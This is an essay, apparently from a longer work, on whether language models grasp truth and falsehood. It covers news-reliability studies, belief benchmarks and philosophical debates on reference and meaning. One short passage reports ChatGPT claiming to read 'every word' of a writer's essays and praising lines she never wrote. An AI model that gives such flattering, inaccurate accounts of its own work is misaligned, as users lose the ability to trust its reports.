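The best evidence about source and register comes from ratings of news outlets. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, an organisation whose reviewers assess accuracy, transparency and editorial standards. The models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but were less accurate on the reliable ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrongly called 35% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so for 32%.

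Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that, rather than being partisan, the models learned to associate certain vocabulary with misinformation, and that some respectable right-leaning outlets share this vocabulary with conspiracy sites. If so, these outlets are like the true reports that contain the word "hoax". The models often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" among the words that had led them to rate an outlet unreliable, but a model's list of reasons is weak evidence of how it reached the rating.

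Loru and colleagues also gave models only an outlet's web address. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. So most of these models' success came from what they had already learned about an outlet.

Loru and colleagues see this as a sign of "epistemia", their term for an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking. The results support a more modest conclusion, because an outlet's record is good evidence of its reliability, and its homepage may not show whether it corrects its mistakes. Someone who knows a newspaper well could also rate it from its name. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, audited eight models and found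 that the larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information. Declining makes sense if a rating is supposed to rest on knowledge of the outlet.

Rating an outlet is also different from judging a statement, since reliable newspapers print errors and a disreputable site can give the right date for an election. Researchers could take true and false statements, attribute each one to both a reputable and a disreputable outlet, and see whether the model's verdicts depend on the outlet or on whether the statement is true.

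### Correcting a belief when nobody asked

Some experiments show almost the opposite problem: a claim's falsehood affects an answer that shouldn't depend on it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark on the differences between fact, knowledge and belief. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether X is true or false.

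The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, reports results for 24 models on 13,000 questions across all tasks. GPT-4o confirmed that the user held a stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. These models usually classified false claims correctly. According to Science Media Centre Spain, the most recent models were more than 90% reliable when asked simply whether something was true.

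In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase the Question*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the task with ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using 18 ways of expressing a belief, 500 true claims and 500 false ones. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were right about 14 points more often when the claim was false.

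The reversal suggests that the models were answering the wrong question. If a user seriously doubts a true claim, a model that checks the claim may answer "No", as though asked whether the user is right to doubt it. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they told the models not to check facts, and fell to 37.2% when they told the models to check them.

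An instruction not to check facts might just make a model say yes more often, which would raise its score because yes is always right in this task. Nguyen and Salim addressed this in a separate experiment, where they reduced the influence of the claim's words on the answer by weakening the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier tokens. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When the question was "Is it true that X?", accuracy on the false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't just begun to say yes to everything. The effect was clear in only one of the ten models, and Nguyen and Salim didn't test any of the leading closed models.

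KaBLE is evidence against the simplest form of the commentary explanation, that models respond only to surface wording. The user's question repeats their statement almost word for word, so a program that matched wording would always answer "Yes". Models don't, so something about the claim itself must be influencing their answers. That could be either its falsehood or its conflict with common opinion, because KaBLE's false claims are clearly false and well-informed people reject them.

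Wording still affects the verdict. Nguyen and Salim found that when a user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models they tested were right at least 73% of the time on both true and false claims. When the user claimed to be "100% confident", accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims but barely changed on true ones. The user's stated confidence has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

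### People use the same cues

People also judge claims by their wording, their source and what others think. An article in Scientific American argues that language models can't evaluate news as people do, but the human evaluation it describes includes considering the source's reputation and whether the claimed event could realistically have happened. If relying on such cues meant not understanding "false", people often wouldn't understand it either.

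Loru and colleagues compared how 50 people without special training and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the reliability of Italian news outlets. Both chose and ranked criteria, then read each outlet's homepage and up to two articles. On the 27 outlets that both could assess, the people's ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The Gemini system identified all the unreliable outlets but also rated many reliable ones as unreliable. The people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, while Gemini gave more to whether an outlet disclosed its owners. In this small sample, the people relied more on style than the model did.

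The comparison with people answers one sceptical argument by showing that relying on cues is compatible with understanding the word "false". Another argument remains, because a verdict reached through cues may still be poor evidence about the facts. The pupil with the rule about "always" understands "false", but her marks are little evidence of what she knows about the subject.

There is also a difference between treating a cue as evidence and following it as a rule. In the invented collection of 1,000 passages, 400 of the 500 that contain "hoax" are false. A reader who knew only that a passage contained the word should put the odds of falsehood at 4 to 1. Suppose she then finds a museum's account of the Piltdown fraud, and that finding such an account is 100 times more likely if the passage is true. The new odds of falsehood are

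4/1 × 1/100 = 4/100,

which is a probability of about 4%. She should now call the passage true. Someone who follows the rule will go on calling it false, however much evidence he finds.

People sometimes weigh a cue in a passage as evidence and sometimes simply follow it, and a model may do one on some subjects and the other elsewhere. Researchers can check by keeping the cue while adding stronger and stronger evidence against what it suggests. If the verdict changes once the evidence outweighs the cue, the model was using the cue much as a careful reader would.

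## What it takes to have the concept of truth

The pupil who marks statements "false" by a silly rule still knows what the word means. Some sceptics think a language model lacks even this knowledge because it has no concept of truth, so nothing it writes can mean "false", however many statements it labels correctly. Mácha (2026) defends this claim in *Language Without Propositions*.

Mácha, a philosopher at Masaryk University, argues that models hallucinate, or fluently and confidently state falsehoods, because they represent meaning at the level of tokens, while truth and falsity belong to sentences or propositions. (A proposition is what a sentence says, so a sentence and its translation express the same one.) Only a whole claim can be true or false, not words like "Eiffel", "Tower" or "Rome". If nothing inside the model represents the whole claim, then nothing inside it can be true or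 false.

Mácha concludes that a model is worse off than a person who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Such a person could tell the truth if he wanted to, because he understands the standard he ignores, whereas a model, according to Mácha, has no such standard.

### Representing truth and having a source of truths

Mácha separates two problems. The truth representation problem is that a model has no internal format for claims that can be true or false. The truth source problem is that nothing in its training text or in a user's prompt reliably marks which claims are true. A model could have either problem without the other. A model trained only on true sentences might still blend "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Colosseum is in Rome" into a falsehood. And a perfect format for claims would be of little use if all the model's sources were wrong.

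A model's wrong verdicts don't by themselves show that it lacks the concept of truth. Someone locked in a room with nothing but forged newspapers would sincerely call many true statements false. She would do so because she has no reliable source of information, even though she has the concept of truth.

To represent a proposition, Mácha argues, a model needs a discrete unit that can combine with others and that has a truth value or a probability. Engineers should be able to find the unit and change it on its own, and training should tie it to a checkable state of affairs or to a good substitute, such as a curated database. Part of his evidence that models lack such units comes from attempts to edit models. After De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that had named Namibia as the capital of Namibia, the model became less likely to give Moscow as the capital of Russia.

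This shows that the model doesn't keep its facts in separate slots, but not that it has no facts. Mácha grants that current models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors (lists of numbers), so his objection is to the format. People have the concept of truth, yet nobody has shown that human memory keeps each belief in a slot that could be changed without affecting its neighbours. Separate slots might reduce hallucinations, but requiring them for the concept of truth seems too strict.

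The claim about tokens also needs qualifying. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, not Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, not Paris" contain the same words. A program that had only the meanings of the separate words would have to give both the same verdict. But a language model's activations draw on the surrounding text, so by the end of the sentence they can depend on the whole claim. We need experiments to find out whether they carry anything like its truth value, since we can't tell from the fact that the input arrives as tokens.

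Mácha has another argument that relies less on the format. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can interpret a speaker only if we consider most of the speaker's beliefs true. Mácha thinks models hallucinate too pervasively to meet this condition. He is answering David Chalmers, who had pointed out that people also give many wrong answers and that models are consistently right on many subjects. Chalmers seems to have the stronger case, since the most recent models in the KaBLE study were usually right when asked simply whether a claim was true. Mácha replies that people err against a background of beliefs they can use to justify a claim. A model, he says, generates everything by one statistical mechanism, but a person's true and false beliefs also come from one brain.

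### Correspondence and coherence

Whether a model has the concept of truth depends on what the concept is. Mácha takes truth to be correspondence to the facts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also assumes correspondence, and gives it an exact form. It treats a proposition P as a set of possible worlds, where each world is a way things could be. If w* is the actual world, then

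P is true if and only if w* ∈ P,

where ∈ means "belongs to". The proposition that the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome in 1994 contains all the worlds in which it did, and the actual world isn't one of them.

To have the concept of truth, a model would have to understand that a statement's truth depends on how the world is, whatever people say. One behavioural test is to tell the model that a storm destroyed a bridge overnight, that nobody has noticed yet, and that all the morning papers list the bridge as open, and then ask whether "The bridge is open" is true. A program that goes by what people in the story say would answer "Yes". A model that answers "No" in many such stories can distinguish fact from opinion, at least when someone describes both. A correspondence theorist may also want the model's own words to be connected to real things such as bridges, and no story can test for that connection.

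Keeping fact and opinion apart is harder than it looks when one is scoring a model. *A Categorical Analysis* counts a model as free of hallucination in a situation h if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every proposition the model's answer conveys is among those a person could get by consulting what people have written. This defines hallucination, not truth, and the definition allows for false propositions that were already in the human set. A model that did nothing but follow human commentary could therefore get a perfect score.

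On the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits into a consistent body of beliefs or propositions. A model would have to work out which claims are consistent with each other. Testers can ask it whether a set of statements can all be true, and they can search its own answers for contradictions. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that on this theory, or on a consensus theory that ties truth to agreement, one could argue that a model's outputs rest on truth conditions.

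If truth were agreement with the accepted body of writing, a model that followed this writing would be tracking truth, and the commentary and truth-tracking explanations would no longer compete. But a widely accepted error would then count as true. Bertrand Russell, whom Mácha quotes, objected to the coherence theory by pointing out that a novel can be perfectly consistent without being true. For example, a novelist could move the Eiffel Tower to Rome and make every other detail fit.

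Mácha adds that models don't achieve coherence in the theory's sense, because they keep the sequence of tokens coherent rather than the logical relations between propositions. Testers could check this with claims that conflict but share few words. For example, "The Eiffel Tower has never left Paris" is incompatible with "In 1996 Lena climbed Gustave Eiffel's most famous building during a day trip from Naples", because Naples is too far from Paris for such a trip. A model could continue either sentence smoothly without detecting the conflict, so one that reliably found such conflicts would be doing more than keeping its prose smooth.

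### A disquotation test

Deflationists set a weaker requirement. According to *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* (1997), an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism, Paul Horwich defines having the concept of truth rather than truth itself. On his definition, someone has the concept exactly when they are disposed to accept every unproblematic sentence of the form "The proposition that p is true if and only if p".

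For falsehood, the corresponding requirement is to treat "It is false that p" and "not p" alike wherever they occur. With the Eiffel Tower, a test might use pairs like these:

| Kind of item | Wording with "false" | Wording with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "It is false that the tower was moved to Rome. Agree or disagree?" | "The tower was not moved to Rome. Agree or disagree?" |
| Inference | "Suppose it is false that the tower was moved to Rome. Should Lena look for it there?" | "Suppose the tower was not moved to Rome. Should Lena look for it there?" |
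| Embedded clause | "Either it is false that the tower was moved to Rome, or the guidebook is wrong. The guidebook is right. Was the tower moved to Rome?" | "Either the tower was not moved to Rome, or the guidebook is wrong. The guidebook is right. Was the tower moved to Rome?" |

The clauses embedded in longer sentences matter most. Someone who says "Either it is false that the tower was moved to Rome, or the guidebook is wrong" hasn't said whether the tower was moved, so a habit of commenting on passages does little to help them work out what the sentence implies.

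To score an item, compare the probabilities of the same answer. Suppose the model gives "Agree" a probability of 0.93 with "false" and 0.90 with "not". The gap is 0.03, which looks good, but a program that agreed with everything would have no gap at all. So the test also needs the opposite claim, "It is true that the tower was moved to Rome". If "Agree" now gets 0.04, the gap from the first wording is 0.89. A model that has mastered the word should show small gaps between equivalent wordings and large ones between opposites, over many statements. (These numbers are invented.)

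A model that wrongly says the tower is in Rome can still pass the test, as long as it also denies that this claim is false. The test therefore measures command of the word "false", not whether the model's verdicts track the facts. A model could have the concept of truth in this sense and still take most of its verdicts from common opinion.

Deflationists disagree about how strong the "if and only if" is. If it means only that both sides happen to have the same truth value, matching answers about the actual tower are enough. Horwich thinks the two sides necessarily have the same truth value, so the test should also ask about hypothetical cases, such as whether the claim would have been true if engineers had moved the tower.

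The test has to exclude some sentences, such as "This sentence is false", which would be true if and only if it were false. Logicians have proposed several ways to do this. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) uses one that admits only "positive" sentences, in which "true" stands under an even number of negations. This rule excludes "This sentence is not true", which has one negation, but it also excludes the harmless "What the guide said is not true", so it is too strict for everyday talk. A speaker who has the concept of truth should accept the pattern for ordinary sentences and balk at paradoxical ones, but doesn't need a rule that separates the two exactly.

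### Whether to ask for more

Cappelen and Dever use deflationism to answer the charge that ChatGPT lacks the concept of truth. If the deflationists are right, they argue, having the concept is "a very light weight requirement". A speaker only has to use "true" properly in a few disquotational contexts, which ChatGPT surely can. When they asked it whether "Bergen is in Norway" is true or false, it replied that this was true and added that Bergen is a city in Norway, so it went from calling the claim true to making the claim itself. Anyone who means a richer notion of truth, they say, needs to explain which one and why models lack it.

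The challenge is fair, since people who make the charge rarely explain what they mean by it. But the Bergen exchange is weak evidence, because a model that followed commentary would very likely have written the same thing. Cappelen and Dever also report that ChatGPT summarises the main theories of truth better than most undergraduates who have studied philosophy. That is even weaker evidence, because encyclopedias contain such summaries and plenty of people use "true" well without having heard of any of the theories.

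Philosophers also disagree about whether deflationism is the right standard. Cappelen and Dever call it a dominant view, perhaps the dominant one, among specialists on truth, but Mácha reports a prevailing consensus that truth requires correspondence or some other answerability to the world. Cappelen and Dever ask those who want more than deflationism to say what they want, and Mácha says he wants propositions tied to checkable states of affairs.

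The two sides may not be talking about the same concept. *"True" as Ambiguous* (2008) argues that the word expresses both a deflationary concept and a substantial one, and that substantial truths are deflationary truths of a certain kind. For instance, someone who likes liquorice might say "It's true that liquorice is delicious" while denying that people who hate it are mistaken. But she would say that people who think the Eiffel Tower is in Rome are mistaken. On this view, a sceptic could grant that models have the deflationary concept but deny that they have the substantial one. Testers could at least check whether a model treats disagreement about liquorice differently from disagreement about the tower.

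The deflationist reply has a further problem. Suppose a short program replaces "It is false that" with "It is not the case that" and passes the result to a second program. The pair will treat the two wordings alike in every context, even if the second program is Bender and Koller's octopus, but the replacement rule wouldn't give the octopus a concept it lacked before. Horwich's condition avoids this result because it requires *accepting* sentences, and one can't accept "The proposition that p is true if and only if p" without understanding p.

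So the requirement is easy to meet only for someone who already understands the sentences. If deflationism is right, whether a model means anything by "false" depends on whether it means anything by "not" and by "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome". A model that understood both, and how to combine them, would need nothing more to mean "false". That helps Cappelen and Dever against the charge as people usually put it, but it doesn't weaken the octopus argument.

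### Running the argument backwards

Cappelen and Dever have another reply, which they prefer. They set out the sceptic's argument like this:

1. Anything that is competent in a language has the concept of truth.
2. ChatGPT has no such concept.
3. So ChatGPT isn't competent in any language.

They find support for the first premise in several leading theories of language. David Lewis, for example, based languages on conventions of truthfulness and trust. But they keep this premise and reverse the argument. ChatGPT obviously has linguistic competence, they argue, so it has the concept of truth.

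This looks like cheating, and they defend it with the example of a murder investigation. Detectives suspect Smith of killing Jones. Someone objects that the killer must own a gun and that Smith doesn't. If the detectives have Smith's signed confession, and the objector knows only that fewer than half the people in the area own guns, the detectives should conclude that Smith owns one. But if they know only that Smith owed Jones money, and a careful search of his house and the gun shop's records turns up no sign of a gun, they should start to doubt that he did it.

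A little probability makes the point general. If competence guarantees the concept, then

P(concept) ≥ P(competence).

Someone who is 90% sure that ChatGPT is competent must be at least 90% sure that it has the concept of truth, while someone who is only 20% sure that it has the concept can be at most 20% sure that it is competent. Both positions are consistent, and the first premise doesn't favour either.

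The reversed argument isn't circular in form, but whether its premises hold depends on what "competence" means. If it means producing grammatical and fitting answers, everyone agrees that ChatGPT has it, but the first premise loses its support, because Lewis was writing about speakers who mean what they say. If it means understanding what one says, the first premise is plausible, but Bender and Koller use their octopus thought experiment to argue that models don't have it.

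So the reversal works against a sceptic who simply assumes that models lack the concept of truth, and Cappelen and Dever say it is strongest there. But it begs the question against a sceptic who offers a rival explanation of the models' fluent answers, unless someone shows that explanation fails. Cappelen and Dever accept that a substantial case against understanding would need a separate answer before the reversal could succeed.

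### Lookup and the point of the word

A sceptic can say that a program would pass simple disquotation tests just by looking up sentences in a large enough collection of human commentary. Fact-checking columns print "It is false that the tower was moved" next to "The tower was not moved", so a program could learn to treat the two sentences alike without understanding either.

This reply is less convincing for harder tests. Testers could invent 20 claims about an imaginary island and supply the facts that make each one true or false. They could then say that a guide made five of the claims, and ask whether exactly two of the five are true. There are 15,504 ways to choose the five, and the number in the question can be anything from zero to five, which makes 93,024 different questions. Nobody has ever commented on any of them, but a program could answer them all by working out each claim's truth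 value and counting, using only the supplied facts and a rule. Testers could also tell the model that a statement is "sark" if and only if things are not as it says, and use that made-up word in place of "false", because the training text contains no pattern of people calling statements "sark".

General principles also make good test items. "A conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are true" covers every conjunction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it can't be derived from the separate instances of the deflationist's pattern. A model that handled only one instance at a time might therefore get particular conjunctions right but misapply the principle to claims whose wording it hasn't seen. If a model did well on all of this, lookup would no longer plausibly explain how it uses the word.

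Michael Dummett's objection would remain. When he published "Truth" in 1959, philosophers usually debated whether truth was correspondence or coherence, and he saw that this debate was not the most illuminating approach (Klempner 2017, *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'*). He argued that one could master the equivalences between "p" and "It is true that p" without grasping the point of calling statements true. He compared truth to winning a game, where a list of the final positions that count as wins leaves out that players try to win.

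A system might sort statements perfectly into "true" and "false" without any grasp that people try to assert the true ones and give up the false ones. Similarly, a chart could sort finished grids of noughts and crosses by whether they contain three in a row. The chart would be correct both for the usual game, in which three in a row wins, and for the version people play in which it loses, so someone who had only the chart wouldn't know which grids to aim for.

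Horwich, a deflationist, replies in *Is truth a normative concept?* that it is not. He distinguishes a concept that has normative import from one whose function is normative. "Poisonous" might illustrate the difference, since its function is to describe, but whether something is poisonous matters a great deal to whether we should eat it. Deflationists can also treat "Assert only what is true" as shorthand for a very long list of instructions, such as "assert that snow is white only if snow is white" and "assert that the tower moved only if it moved". The word "true" saves us from writing out the list, and Dummett's point is about the practice of asserting.

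A sceptic could object that models lack the concept of truth, or that they don't grasp the point of asserting. The same evidence would answer either objection. It would have to show that the way a model labels statements affects what it does when nobody asks about truth. Suppose a model sorts new statements into piles A and B, with no mention of "true" or "false", and then plans a journey for which some of them matter. If it grasps the point of asserting, it should rely on the true pile, and when new evidence moves a statement to the other pile, it should drop the plans that depended on that statement. Asked to supply the lie in two truths and a lie, it should choose from the false pile, then go back to relying on the true one when the game is over.

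A model that sorted the statements perfectly but kept using the false ones in its plans would be a real case of what Dummett described. The models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested came close when they rejected a claim on request but supported it in a report. Like the copywriter, though, they may only have been writing what they were asked to write.

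## Whether "true" and "false" must be connected to the world

A model might use "false" correctly in every sentence, and even rely on its own judgments of what is true or false to plan journeys. A sceptic could still object that these judgments aren't about the world, because the model learned everything from text. If "Eiffel Tower" in the model's output doesn't refer to anything, then the model isn't making a claim about the tower when it answers "False" to a sentence containing that name.

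This objection assumes a grounding requirement, where grounding is whatever connects words to the things they are about. It combines two conditions:

1. Reference: the words in the statement stand for things. "Eiffel Tower" stands for a particular tower, and "Rome" for a particular city.
2. Assessment: whoever calls the statement true or false can relate it to the facts, so that the verdict depends on where the tower is.

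The woman locked in a room with forged newspapers meets the first condition but not the second. If the papers convince her that Rome is the capital of Spain, she is wrong about Rome, and she couldn't be unless her word "Rome" referred to the city.

For a simple sentence made of a name *a* and a description *F*, the usual rule is

"a is F" is true if and only if the thing "a" refers to is one of the things "F" applies to.

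If the name refers to nothing, there is no object to apply the rule to. "The Zorbel Tower was moved to Rome" isn't true, but not because of where any tower is.

### A dictionary and a talking machine

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries, so a learner who knows no other language never learns what any of the words mean. Harnad thought that a computer manipulating symbols by rules is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only because people interpret them.

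His solution was to tie some basic words to perception and build the others from them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" before she has seen a zebra.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam considered a machine that could converse about apples but could not recognise an apple or do anything with one. Two such machines could keep talking about apples after every apple had disappeared. Putnam granted that the programmers had seen apples, but he thought this link was too weak to make the machine's words refer to apples. He compared its talk to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill.

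The argument shows that the machine can't tell when the facts change, which is a failure of assessment. It is less convincing as a reason to think that the machine's words don't refer to things in the world. A prisoner who knows the Eiffel Tower only from books would go on describing it in the same way if it collapsed this morning. She would then be saying false things about the tower, so her words would still refer to it.

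Another difference is that programmers wrote the rules of Putnam's machine, whereas a language model's weights depend on text that people wrote partly because of how things were in the world. This connects the model to the world through those people's words, but if the model has no search tools, the connection ends when training does.

### How "false" gets its connection

Harnad's solution works for "zebra" but not for "false", because false statements have nothing visible in common. The word "false" has to get its connection to the world from the sentence it applies to. When someone says it is false that the tower was moved to Rome, the words "the tower", "moved" and "Rome" provide that connection. When someone says it is false that three plus five is nine, the connection is whatever connects people to numbers. So a model that is connected to towers and cities doesn't need a separate connection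 to falsehood. If "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome" refer, and "moved" applies to things that have moved, then the tower's history determines whether the passage is false, and therefore whether the answer "False" is correct.

Usually, the user writes the passage that the model judges. For example, a user types "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994" and asks whether it is true. Her words refer to the tower whatever kind of machine reads them, and the model adds only the word "false". Whether the model's own words refer to anything matters more when it goes on to say where the tower is.

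### Words with a history

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view to models. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. His "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only thing he has read about him is false. If ants formed the same sentence in the sand by chance, they wouldn't have said anything.

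The difference is that Luke's word has a history that leads back through the article and earlier writers to Peano. The strings in a model's training text have such histories too, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the sceptic is wrong to treat them as bare form. They also borrow an example from Putnam, who helped found externalism. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to experts who know the difference.

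A model's words inherit their reference in this way only if the model belongs to the community of speakers, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such an intention, but they argue that isolation from the world is no obstacle. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to chat through it, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. This seems right, but Izzy has a human mind, and that may be why we readily count him as a speaker.

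Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model can refer to things without having intentions. He starts from Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone first gives a thing its name and speakers then pass the name along a chain. Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that models have no mental states and therefore no intentions, but he argues that a model's design can also keep a name attached to the same thing, because developers build the model to apply words as its training text does. If he is right, even Bender and Koller's octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one.

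Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that models' words refer but rejects this explanation. He objects that models don't use words in "just the same way" as people, because they learn from statistics over vectors and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. The objection seems too strong, since Koch needs only the reference to stay the same. A blind speaker can't pick out a red ball by sight either, but her word "red" still refers to the color.

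Green's own account uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili might say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The speaker has still produced a Swahili sentence, and it is true if the dog is barking. Dust that settled into the same shapes would contain no words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. This account has an advantage over the causal one because it covers "not" and "every" as well as names.

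But sensitivity to grammar can't be enough. If a program on a distant planet generated sentences from an invented grammar that happened to match Swahili, its "mbwa" wouldn't mean dog. The traveller's word is Swahili because he got it from Swahili speakers, so Green seems to need a causal history as well. Koch has since defended the causal account in a reply to Green.

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy object as internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They accept the externalist argument for names and for natural kinds such as water, but doubt that it extends much further. It is hard to say what "democracy" would trace back to, or what place "here" refers to when a model writes it. It is also hard to say what "false" would trace back to, since nobody ever pointed at falsehood and named it. This is not a great difficulty if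 "false" is connected to the world through sentences, but that still leaves unexplained what connects "moved", in the sentence about the tower, to the world.

Baggio and Murphy further argue that neither models nor their words can refer, because only people refer. This is hard to reconcile with what they accepted about names. They also think it obvious that nothing would follow if a model trained only on photographs of accidental ant trails became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. An externalist can agree, because the trails, unlike the text of Wikipedia, have no history that leads back to Peano.

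### Whether a speaker has to mean it

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the dispute about intentions as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

A communicative intention is, roughly, an intention to get something across to an audience partly by letting them recognise that intention. Cappelen and Dever accept the first two claims and reject the third. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept the last two and reject the first.

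The case for the second claim begins with ambiguous words. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, and if so, what "bat" meant depended on her and not on the obvious interpretation. They argue more generally that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them. She needn't do this consciously. An implicit intention is enough, by which they mean a connection from her internal representations to what she says.

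For the third claim, they point out that a model first turns text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number in either sense. Training then rewards the model only for predicting further tokens. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they argue that nothing inside it indicates that its numbers stand for words.

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots lack communicative intentions, partly because post-training scores whole texts without consistently favouring any particular message. They reject the second claim, based on how people talk. Someone who says "tennis bat" when she means to say "tennis racket" has still produced the word "bat", although she didn't intend to. In another example, a doctor sends a nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who gives a patient a test at four can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

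So what a sentence means can differ from anything its producer had in mind. On their account, whether a speaker has uttered "bat" or "racket" depends on which item was selected from the speaker's mental vocabulary, and that item has a history going back to whoever coined the word. They think the right theory of human language already covers chatbots, so no new theory of meaning is needed. In their view, the right theory is not the dominant one, which bases meaning on intentions.

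This also accounts for Sita's case, because she selected the item for the animal. It also brings the two sides closer than they appear. An item in a mental vocabulary that produces a word is similar to a connection between an internal representation and what someone says, which is all that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. If so, it matters a great deal whether a model has separate internal states for the two kinds of bat.

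There is evidence that models have such states. The token number is only the input, and the activations also depend on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on the 2018 model BERT in which the activations for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that any set of vectors allows endless interpretations, but so does any pattern of firing neurons considered on its own. If Sita's history with bats settles what her neurons represent, we need a reason why a model's history with text about bats couldn't settle what its activations represent.

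The argument from ambiguity is weakest for verdicts. If a user writes "A bat is stuck in the window. True or false?", she has already settled which sense of "bat" she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for something like this in discussing "tall", where they set aside outputs that are "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. They could still deny that the model's "False" is a word of English.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that chatbots are useful. On their view, people reading a chatbot's answer pretend that a competent speaker produced it and give it "ersatz meaning", which often leads them to true beliefs and even knowledge. Stone and Stojnić think such accounts make it awkward to say what is wrong with a chatbot's mistakes. Their example is the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It replied that it was reading "every word" and praised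 lines she had never written. The natural criticism is that these statements were false, which assumes that they meant something. Baggio and Murphy raise a similar worry. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, then "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only under a reader's interpretation (he taught in Turin).

That drawback is real but bearable, because a reader who gives "False" its ordinary meaning can still check whether the model produces the word mostly when statements are false. Similarly, a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature even though the thermometer has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore accept the truth-tracking explanation of a model's verdicts while denying that the verdicts mean anything by themselves.

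A model's outputs might also get their meaning from the intentions of the people who built it, even if the model has none of its own. A station sign that displays "Train delayed" means what it does because engineers designed it to report delays. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but he thinks its outputs can have meaning and truth-values derivatively, and he appeals to the intention behind its design. Stone and Stojnić doubt that design can give a chatbot's outputs meaning, because nobody decided that the chatbot should express a particular claim in particular words. "False" is more like the sign than most outputs are, because developers train models to answer true-or-false questions correctly, though they don't choose the verdict on each passage.

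### Meaning from a role in reasoning

Inferentialists hold that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning: which conclusions it allows and what would justify using it. The standard example is "and". Someone who accepts A and accepts B may conclude "A and B", and someone who accepts "A and B" may conclude either part. On this view, a speaker who reliably reasons this way means *and* by the word, and doesn't need any contact with objects to mean it.

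"True" fits this pattern very well. Its main rule is disquotation, and an inferentialist would say that a model that followed this rule in all its reasoning had most of what it takes to mean *true*. Inferentialism is also the theory of meaning that best suits a language model, since the model's training consists largely of connections between words. How much of a word's role a model can learn from text is a separate, partly mathematical question.

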